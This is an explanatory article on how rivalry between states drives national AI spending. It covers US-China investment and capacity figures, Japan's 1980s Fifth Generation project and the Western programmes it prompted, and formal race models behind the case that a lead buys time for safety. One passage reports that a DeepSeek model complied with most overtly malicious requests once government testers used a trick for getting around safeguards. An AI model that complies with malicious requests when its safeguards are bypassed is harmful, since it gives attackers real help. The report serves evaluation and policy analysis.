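# Rivalry between states as a driver of national AI investment, and the case for keeping a buffer

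## How fear of a rival becomes a reason to spend

Governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) for several reasons, including medical research, economic growth, defence and rivalry with other states. A government may fear that a rival will get advanced AI first, or that a foreign supplier will withhold the chips and services its own AI depends on. It may then pay in advance for a buffer, meaning a margin of protection against either event. Most examples come from the contest between the United States and China, but Japan, European countries and Gulf states have spent for similar reasons.

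The contest centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data, and training and using them both take computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Access to such chips is the most important ingredient of AI development, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The paper also argues that the United States must stay ahead of China, a view in which Anthropic has a commercial stake because Chinese developers are its competitors.

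The size of the United States' lead over China depends on the measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, divides the race into compute, models and applications, and puts American compute at ten times China's. The gap in models is much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the best American model a 2.7% lead in March 2026 and notes that the two countries' models had traded first place several times since early 2025. For applications, *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites conflicting surveys. In one, 83% of Chinese organisations use generative AI, against 65% of American ones. In another, 26.3% of working-age Americans use AI, against 15.4% in China. CSIS also argues that the two countries have invested differently,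 with American investors putting historic sums into frontier models while China has made narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products.

### From an estimate to a political response

Spending driven by fear of a rival tends to follow a sequence. Officials, or companies that advise them, estimate how far the rival has come. They begin to fear falling behind, and somebody argues that the country needs a margin. The government then provides money or changes rules, for instance by speeding up permits for data centres. People at home may face higher taxes or electricity bills, or lose a legal protection. They respond by voting, campaigning locally or going to court, which limits what the government can do next.

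A government that misjudges a rival's capacity will also misjudge how large a margin it needs. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centres in China for the research firm SemiAnalysis, when published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of fifteen. A government that believed the highest estimate would want a much larger margin than one that believed the lowest.

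Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, drew the middle of this sequence as a causal loop diagram, a chart of arrows showing which quantities push others up or down. When a rival's AI power grows, a state adds chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, and the model has the rival respond in the same way. These additions arrive after delays of different lengths, so a country can have plenty of chips but too little electricity to run them. Each side can also try to damage the other's supplies. The diagram is a set of hypotheses that Clancy and Naugle have not yet simulated, and it leaves out competing domestic uses of water and electricity, where much of the political trouble starts.

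### Two kinds of buffer

A buffer can be a lead, which is the number of months a rival needs to match the best AI models a country has now. If one country has a model in January that its rival first equals in September, the lead in January was eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used "buffer" in this sense in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that a lead allows time to make the technology safe.

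A buffer can also be domestic capacity: chips, factories, power, data centres and models under a state's own control, which keep working if foreign supply stops. Amodei meant only a lead, but this section uses the word for both because governments defend both by pointing to a rival. For example, a tax office that runs its AI on rented foreign servers loses the service on the day the supplier withdraws. If the state owns a data centre that can carry a third of the work, that third is its buffer. Clancy and Naugle propose a similar measure for a whole country, the fraction of its compute that it controls. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) describes a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network, with at least 80% home-grown technology.

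Only one side can hold a lead, and it shrinks whenever that side stops advancing, whereas both sides can have domestic capacity at once. A data centre is still useful when the rival has built one too. A country can also lead with little domestic capacity. The United States, for example, is ahead in AI chips, but its chip designers rely heavily on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture them.

### The security dilemma

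One country's buffer can look like a threat to another. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. Suppose two countries have ten large data centres each, and neither plans any harm. Country A worries about losing foreign supply and builds five more. Country B cannot tell whether A wants insurance or superiority, since the same buildings would serve either purpose, so it builds five too. The balance is back where it started, both have paid for five data centres, and A now has B's new construction to worry about. Holding back would have saved A the money but left it exposed if B had turned out to be hostile.

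China's response to American export controls, which limit sales abroad of goods such as advanced chips, fits this pattern. Faced with these controls, Beijing made "independent and controllable" AI a key objective, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute on China.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues (2022) model the security dilemma together with features of patent races, where the prize is uncertain and arriving first brings an advantage. They found particular danger between closely matched competitors. They also found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The result about close rivals favours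 a wide lead, but trying to open one also prompts the other side to build.

Hatz reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. Its generality probably makes the security dilemma worse, since an outside observer who can recognise a missile silo may not be able to tell whether a data centre serves hospitals, an army or both.

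### Why a state would pay, and what companies already spend

The economic argument for public money is that a buffer can be worth more to a country than to the company that would build it. Suppose a chip factory costs $10 billion and would bring its owner only $8 billion, because foreign chips are cheaper in normal times, but would also spare the rest of the economy an expected $5 billion in losses from a cut-off in supply. The factory is worth $13 billion to the country, yet no company will build it unless someone adds at least $2 billion. Economists call the $5 billion an externality, a benefit that goes to people outside the transaction. A Chinese commentator quoted in China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* argues that AI in general has "strong externalities" and needs state banks and funds because the market alone supplies too little capital.

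However, companies already invest far more than governments do. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion, close to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence. This is a good argument against subsidising a lead, since the leading companies already earn money from it. But they are not paid for the benefit to everyone else of using the lead to slow down for safety, so that part of the externality remains. The argument is also weaker for domestic capacity that would run at a loss in normal times, because heavy spending on other things does not provide it. Private investment is also not certain to continue, since all of the five companies except Microsoft spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026.

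Comparing the United States with China on AI requires several measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers private investment in AI companies, such as venture capital, along with public money and state-backed supercomputers. *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, forecasts capital spending on data centres, chips and other equipment. Everlyn and colleagues measured data centres by their electrical capacity, in gigawatts (GW).

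| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Capital spending on AI infrastructure, 2026 (forecast) | about $800 billion | $139 billion | Rhodium Group |
| Public money for AI | $20.4 billion in federal grants and contracts, 2013–24 | about $184 billion from state guidance funds, 2000–23 | Stanford HAI |
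| State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 | 41 (all of North America) | 85 | Stanford HAI |
| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | Everlyn and colleagues |

In the United States, private investment in AI is many times larger than public spending. Federal grants and contracts for AI totaled about $5.9 billion in 2024, while Stanford HAI's growth figures imply that private investors put some $110 billion into American AI companies that year. But the federal figure excludes tax breaks, loans and guarantees, and a rule change may be worth a great deal to a company without appearing in any budget.

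The Chinese column is harder to read. The private total omits guidance funds, which are state investment funds that seek both profit and policy goals, so it probably understates how much capital China directs to AI. But the funds' $184 billion is not directly comparable with American grants, because the funds invest over a longer period and may earn a return. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* explains that the money came from taxes, land sales and state-owned partners. The line between public and private is also blurred. Three of the companies in Rhodium Group's survey are state-owned telecoms operators, and ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds in Chinese AI.

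Dollar totals also don't reflect differences in prices. Goldman Sachs, cited in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, pointed out that data centres cost far less to build in China, and put Chinese capacity at 60% of the American level in mid-2025. The figures from Everlyn and colleagues imply closer to 43% for 2026. On either estimate, the gap in capacity is much narrower than the gap in spending, although capacity in gigawatts doesn't measure chip quality, where the United States has the advantage.

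### Whether rivalry caused the spending

A government that spends on AI during a rivalry may be doing so for other reasons. The timing of the spending helps show whether the rivalry caused it, as do the reasons given in official documents and any sign of whether the spending would have happened anyway.

Spending that soon follows a rival's advance may be a response to it, provided the date is right. The Chinese data-centre plan made news in June 2026, but Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the sum back to January 2025, when officials launching a set of infrastructure guidelines projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. Nothing that happened in spring 2026 can have prompted that sum. The requirement for 80% domestic technology may be newer, and it is better evidence of rivalry than the total.

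Rivalry is sometimes a stated motive in official documents. The stated purpose of a December 2025 US executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws is to "enhance the United States' global AI dominance", as quoted by Stanford HAI. But such statements are easy to make, and a politician who wants a factory for its jobs may talk about a foreign rival to win more votes for it. Stated reasons are more credible when the terms of the spending match them, for example when recipients are barred from buying from the rival.

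The hardest point to establish is whether governments would have spent the money without a rival. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation supplied about 79% of federal AI grants by value in 2024. Both fund research with or without a rival, so most of that money is poor evidence of fear of China. Stanford SCCEI found that Chinese government venture funds reached poorer regions and tended to back firms with less existing software production than private funds did. The government funds may well have paid for things that private investors would have passed over, but a wish to help poor regions would also explain the pattern. Chips are a clearer case because MERICS found that they receive the heaviest state support of any part of Chinese AI, and they are also what the United States has restricted.

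Four questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow, from Japan's computer project of 1982 to the American debate of autumn 2026:

1. What did the government fear, and how good was its estimate of the rival?
2. What buffer did it buy: a lead, domestic capacity or some of each?
3. Who paid for it at home, including through bills and lost legal protections that appear in no budget?
4. What happened afterwards? The rival may not have done what the government feared, and the buffer may not have held. A buffer that a country never needed can still have been reasonable insurance, if the price was right.

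## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western response, 1982 to 1993

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The ministry called it the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, counting vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors as the first four generations. Politicians and some computer scientists in the United States and Europe feared that Japan would come to dominate computing, as it was starting to dominate memory chips, and their governments funded AI programmes in response. The fear was mistaken, since Japan did not pull ahead in AI, but that alone does not show that the research these governments funded was worthless.

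### What Japan set out to build

MITI chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of the usual list of instructions, and the computer answers questions by drawing conclusions from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Mari's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Mari's grandmother. Each step of this kind is a logical inference. Workstations of the time managed about 100,000 inferences a second, and the project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion. Its designers planned to reach that speed with parallel machines, in which hundreds of processors work on different parts of a problem at once. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, gave translation between languages as a typical use.

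MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, which borrowed staff from Japanese computer companies for three years at a time. According to ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the institute worked first on machines that drew one inference at a time, then on parallel ones, and finally on applications. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. That is about $38 million a year, when IBM alone was spending at least $1.5 billion a year on research and development.

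Accounts of MITI's motives differ. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) holds that MITI hoped to take over the computer industry, as it had succeeded in memory chips, and to answer the charge that Japan only copied American technology. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, an evaluation of the finished project, quotes the aims Shapiro had recorded ten years earlier, which were to build useful systems for the major computer applications of the next decade and to win prestige for Japan through original research open to everyone. This record is the best evidence of the three because Shapiro made it before anyone knew how the project would end.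 It suggests that MITI had commercial hopes but was not secretly planning to dominate the industry.

### The alarm abroad

Japan presented its plans at an international conference in October 1981. Michael Dertouzos, who headed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that Japanese companies would bring American ideas to market first, and wrote to the presidents of American computer companies to warn them. This account comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA, the US defence research agency, commissioned and later stopped funding.

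Much of the alarm in Congress came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They had visited Japan and concluded that it was about to take the lead in AI, as it had with other American inventions. Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and suggested DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond. DARPA had long funded his research, so he stood to benefit, and many of his colleagues thought he was exaggerating.

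The DARPA officials who sought more money for computer research did not share the alarm about Japan. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, had suggested a large increase in autumn 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its project. He and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, later visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. They still used the threat to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper admitted afterwards. In his September 1982 proposal, Kahn justified the spending by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. By May 1983 he was citing the Soviet Union instead, though the research he wanted to fund was much the same.

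Japan was the more persuasive rival in Congress because the trade deficit with Japan was growing and American manufacturers had cut many jobs in the recession of the early 1980s. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, reminded Cooper of "what they have done to us in the automotive industry" and predicted the same for computers. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended substantially more. Supporters of a separate military chip programme pointed to the loss of the American television industry. The comparison with cars was weak because Japanese carmakers had won customers with finished products, whereas the Fifth Generation was a research project with nothing to sell.

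### What each government bought

Congress approved DARPA's programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, in December 1983. Kahn pictured it as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster parallel computers possible, and these would run AI software that could see, understand speech and plan. He wanted to fund this research broadly and let uses emerge. Cooper doubted that Congress would pay for that, so the final plan promised three military applications, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* matches to the three services:

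- For the Army, an autonomous land vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate", a computer that would help with everything from navigation to tactics.
- For the Navy, a battle management system that would estimate where enemy forces were, propose strikes and simulate their results.

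All three applications relied on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying if-then rules. The land vehicle needed one that could apply about 7,000 rules a second, but existing systems managed 50 to 100. DARPA's managers therefore had to design the applications around technology that nobody had yet invented. Two members of a Defense Science Board panel, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks and the engineer Robert Everett, doubted in 1984 that AI was ready. Brooks recommended powerful microcomputers instead, which he thought the market was already improving.

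American companies responded separately. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, brought together eighteen industry leaders, who founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its members sold competing products but shared the cost of research, and those that funded a given line of research had exclusive rights to its patents for three years. IBM and AT&T stayed out partly because such cooperation risked breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. In 1984 Congress limited the damages that a successful plaintiff could recover from a joint research venture to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. More than 173 consortia had registered with the government by 1991. The 1984 change cost taxpayers almost nothing, but customers and rivals who might suffer from collusion lost part of their legal protection.

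Japan invited the British government to join the Fifth Generation project, and a delegation of British officials, academics and business people attended the 1981 conference. The government chose instead to fund its own research through the Alvey programme, in which companies and universities worked together on software, chips and expert systems. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began a larger programme called ESPRIT, which required companies from different member states to collaborate. Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* lists Alvey and MCC among the developments that the "perceived 'threat'" from Japan stimulated.

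| Programme | Years | Approximate cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–93 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Mainly the government |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–93 | $1 billion | DARPA |
| MCC (US) | From 1983 | $300 million in eight years | Member companies |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–90 | £350 million | Government and companies |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion ECU, the unit that preceded the euro | Half the Community, half the participants |

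DARPA alone spent more than twice as much as the Japanese project that had alarmed Congress. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because DARPA's included military applications, but they do not fit the idea that Japan was outspending the United States five to one. The episode was also a mild security dilemma, in which Japan's attempt to prove itself in research led other countries to build up their own efforts.

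### Why Japan's project fell short

ICOT completed five models of parallel computer, and the largest that the IPSJ Computer Museum describes had 512 processors. Shapiro judged that the institute had met its technological goals but had shown only that its approach was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. The work did not lead to commercial success. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the government was offering the software free to anyone (Watkins reproduces the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). This was consistent with the original promise of open research, though the newspaper took it as a sign of failure.

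Part of the trouble was technical. When an ordinary logic program follows one rule to a dead end, it goes back and tries another, which is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors working at once. ICOT therefore adopted what *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) calls committed choice, in which the computer takes the first rule that passes an initial test and never returns to the others. Programs could then run in parallel, but they no longer searched through all possibilities automatically, which had been one of the main attractions of logic programming.

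The project's organisation may have made things worse. Warren blamed a timetable that fixed phases, milestones and hardware in advance, which made it hard to change direction. According to ICOT's own history, it planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, so the timetable was probably less rigid than Warren suggests. Shapiro complained that ICOT's researchers had developed the applications in an artificial setting, when the people who needed them should have done so. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) reports that the companies that had lent staff to ICOT also did not want to sell its machines.

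The companies had a good reason to refuse. Makers of ordinary processors sold them in large numbers and could afford to improve them quickly, so standard workstations overtook ICOT's specialised ones. The same thing happened in the United States to companies that had not used ICOT's languages. Thinking Machines, which DARPA supported, held the speed record for parallel computers in March 1991, but Intel beat it two months later with a machine built from its own standard microprocessors. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Competition from general-purpose chips therefore explains the project's commercial failure better than anything peculiar to Japanese planning.

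### What the Western programmes achieved

Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence either. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle and the pilot's associate before they could do what the agency had promised. The expert systems could not combine their various abilities, and the vision software could not reliably turn camera data into a picture of the surroundings. The battle management project did succeed, and by the late 1980s the Navy was using two of its planning systems extensively.

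DARPA did better with some work outside the three applications. By autumn 1989 one speech recognition system could understand a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. Roland and Shiman count speech as a success, although as late as 1990 the systems could not cope with noisy, stressful settings such as a cockpit. A later project, DART, used expert systems to plan military transport and helped to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's value in the Gulf War justified everything the programme had spent on AI. Checking that claim would require estimates of how much longer the move would have taken with the old methods and what the delay would have cost.

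The other programmes also had mixed results. MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense facts, which became a separate company in the 1990s. Alvey and ESPRIT brought together companies and universities that had seldom worked with each other, but neither enabled European computer makers to match their American and Japanese competitors. In 1990, the year Alvey ended, the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

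### Whether the mistaken fear repaid its cost

The alarm was partly justified, because American buyers did come to depend on Japanese suppliers for memory chips. When those suppliers cut production and the United States imposed tariffs, prices rose steeply and hurt American supercomputer makers. Domestic chip factories would have been a useful buffer against this, but a lead in AI research gave no protection. Congress later helped fund Sematech, a chip-making consortium, to limit further losses.

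On one reading, the fear was mistaken and the money was also misdirected. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of DARPA's goals were premature. Another review, Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending heavily on AI. Computer networking was one of DARPA's strengths, but its managers kept it out of Strategic Computing until the late 1980s, by which time the National Science Foundation had taken the lead. The comparison relies partly on hindsight, since few people in 1983 could have predicted the web. But Brooks's advice to back microcomputers was available at the time, and it turned out to be right.

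On the other reading, the by-products were worth the money even though the fear was mistaken. DARPA's money supported Mach, an operating system for parallel computers that more than 150 sites were using by 1990 and that Apple later drew on for macOS. It also expanded MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips designed by university researchers and students. In Japan the main by-product was trained people. Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers employed on the project, while the New York Times put the number trained at hundreds or perhaps thousands. Staff rotation may explain part of the difference. Warren thought those who returned to their companies took a research culture with them, and that Japanese researchers became much better connected abroad.

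These benefits count in favour of the alarm only if the work would not have happened without it. There is some reason to think this was true of DARPA's work, because Strategic Computing's funding was added to the existing computing budget. However, Kahn's plan came before the scare, and the Reagan administration was already raising defence spending sharply, so he might have won a smaller programme without Japan. MOSIS also began before the scare. It is harder still to credit Strategic Computing with keeping the United States ahead. Roland and Shiman found that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, but many other programmes and companies contributed, and Cooper and Kahn had thought from the start that Japan was on the wrong path.

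On balance, the first reading fits the promised applications and the second fits the general research. Chip manufacturing for universities, speech recognition and operating systems were useful whatever Japan did. The attempt to build reasoning machines within a decade depended much more on the belief that a rival was about to do so, and it fell furthest short. No one knows whether the by-products were worth a billion dollars, because Congress never asked DARPA for an accounting. Congress could have funded the same general research without a Japanese threat, but Cooper, who had to persuade Congress, did not think it would.

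## The argument that a lead over China buys time for safety

American officials in the 1980s wanted a lead over Japan for the markets and weapons it would bring. In the 2020s some AI developers and writers gave a different reason for wanting a lead over China. They expect very capable AI to be dangerous in itself, and they think the leading country can slow down to make its systems safe without being overtaken. A government that accepts this argument restricts its rival in the hope that its own companies will use the lead to be careful.

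### From denying chips to building carefully

The version that Amodei published in January 2026 has five steps:

1. AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive within one or two years, although it may take much longer.
2. Such systems may behave in ways that their makers do not intend, so developers need time to study and correct them.
3. Democracies cannot get this time by stopping, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement.
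4. Chips and chip-making machines are the tightest bottleneck, and China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Refusing to sell them would slow China down during the years that matter most.
5. The delay gives democracies a buffer that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still arriving first.

Amodei cares which country leads in AI because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could make the lead permanent. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such an advantage to repress its own people and dominate other countries. He also recognises that American companies race against each other, and that they would use up the time a lead over China provides unless a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation restrained them.

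The fourth step depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in two years, a chip shortage in China helps preserve the lead. If it takes fifteen, China may have built its own chip industry by then, and the delay would have ended before the United States needed it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in June 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it, for instance by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. This would be possible with a lead of two years but not two months. Aschenbrenner worried less than Amodei about selling chips. He thought China could make adequate ones itself and build power stations faster than the United States, so he was more concerned with stopping Chinese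 spies from stealing American research.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic estimated that the lead over China was "at least several months" and set a target of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic argues that a close race would weaken safety because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States were far ahead.

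Anthropic reports that only three of the 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to prefer that American companies stay ahead. They are weaker evidence that close competition causes carelessness, since American developers faced the same competition and their models refused most of the requests.

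Anthropic has a large commercial stake in this argument. Its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that it had become the world's fourth-most valuable private company (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). But Anthropic has also supported state laws that require developers like itself to disclose their safety practices. Its commercial stake is a reason to check its claims against other evidence, especially those about how Chinese companies keep up.

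### What a slowdown costs

A simple formula shows how much slowing down reduces a lead. Let L be the initial lead, r the leader's speed and q the rival's speed, where a speed of 1 means one month of normal frontier progress per month. After T months, the lead is L − (q − r)T.

Suppose the United States leads by eight months and its developers work at half speed for six months, so that L = 8, r = 0.5 and T = 6. If China continues at normal speed, q = 1 and the lead falls to 8 − (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 5 months. If a chip shortage holds China to q = 0.7, the lead falls only to 8 − (0.7 − 0.5) × 6 = 6.8 months. In both cases, American developers take six months to make three months of progress, which gives safety researchers three extra months to catch up.

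It may look as if the chip shortage has made caution cheaper, but that isn't quite right. With China at 0.7 and American developers at full speed, the lead would have grown to 9.8 months, so slowing down still costs three months. The shortage lets the United States afford a longer slowdown. At half speed, its lead would last 16 months against a rival moving at normal speed and 40 months against one moving at 0.7. (The formula counts the lead in months of normal progress. A rival at 0.7 would need 9.7 months on the calendar to cover a gap of 6.8.)

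The result changes if China progresses partly by copying American models, because its speed then depends on America's. Suppose Chinese developers get half their normal speed from their own research and half from copying, so that q = 0.5 + 0.5r. When American developers drop to half speed, China drops to 0.75, and after six months the lead is 6.5 months instead of 5. Copying also makes it harder for America to pull ahead. If American developers sped up to 1.2, China would speed up to 1.1, and the lead would grow by only 0.6 months in half a year.

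If the United States could stop the copying altogether, China's speed would fall to 0.5, and American developers could work at half speed without losing any of their lead. This is a strong argument for blocking copying if copying accounts for a large part of China's speed. Even then, the benefit of an American slowdown might come late, because Chinese developers could keep learning for some time from models already on the market.

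### What formal models say about close races

The formula doesn't explain why anyone would choose to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a game between teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

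A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its lead determines how careful it is. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The second team could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected value of about 0.2. It gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win also has an expected value of 0.2 (a 0.4 chance of a safe outcome worth 0.5 to the second team). If the leader were more careful, the second team would have a reason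 to take the risk.

The chance of disaster in this example is 60%, and halving the gap raises it to 80%. The model supports the claim that close races are dangerous, and the leader in it uses its lead to take precautions, as Amodei hopes. But enmity matters as much as the gap. If the United States doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by cutting off China's chips, and the dispute doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would still choose a safety level of 0.4.

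Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. The table applies their formulas to a case where µ = 1, which means a team that takes no precautions can beat even the most capable team that takes every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
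| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The figures are probabilities of disaster. They are lowest when teams do not know where they stand in the race, because they cannot tell when skimping on safety would let them win. By this reasoning, governments might do better not to publish precise estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In its model, two companies continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the best AI gets further ahead of that research. Both companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, the leader runs ahead to a chosen distance, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern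 can persist. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, whereas these companies can watch each other and respond. States can too, which makes the newer result the better guide, although Fudenberg and Koh say only that it might apply to the United States and China.

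In a third model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause to make it safe. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two states are almost level, both race unless they regard a catastrophe as much worse than losing. When the gap is wide, under some conditions the leader pauses but the laggard, seeing a small chance to overtake, keeps racing. This gives some support to the idea that a lead makes it easier to be cautious, though the leader's caution may not stop its rival from taking the risk. The paper argues that a mutual pause can serve both states' interests. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

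### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to about nine months, partly because the methods differed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index and uses it to estimate how far behind in time the best Chinese models are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, on nine tests in five fields, including mathematics and cyber security. Two of the tests were not public, so the developer could not have trained the model on the answers. Other analysts report the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives monthly figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a lower figure.

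| Source | What it compares | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models, June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
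| China Daily | American and Chinese models, October 2026 | Around 3% |

Stanford HAI's figure for March 2026 was 2.7%, while Bloomberg Intelligence put the average at 10% to 15% over the 12 months before June. The two must have measured different things, so the percentages do not form a trend. Neither can be converted into a lead in months.

As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a lead is hard to measure in months because companies release models at intervals, and a new Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. Counting from the release of the weaker American model overstates the gap, and counting from the stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each country's models. The choice of method can change the estimate considerably. Epoch AI put the gap between closed models and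 open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download, at four months or eight index points. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months.

Opinion about America's lead changed quickly after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, and that this "cushion" might have collapsed. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month gap (reported in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*).

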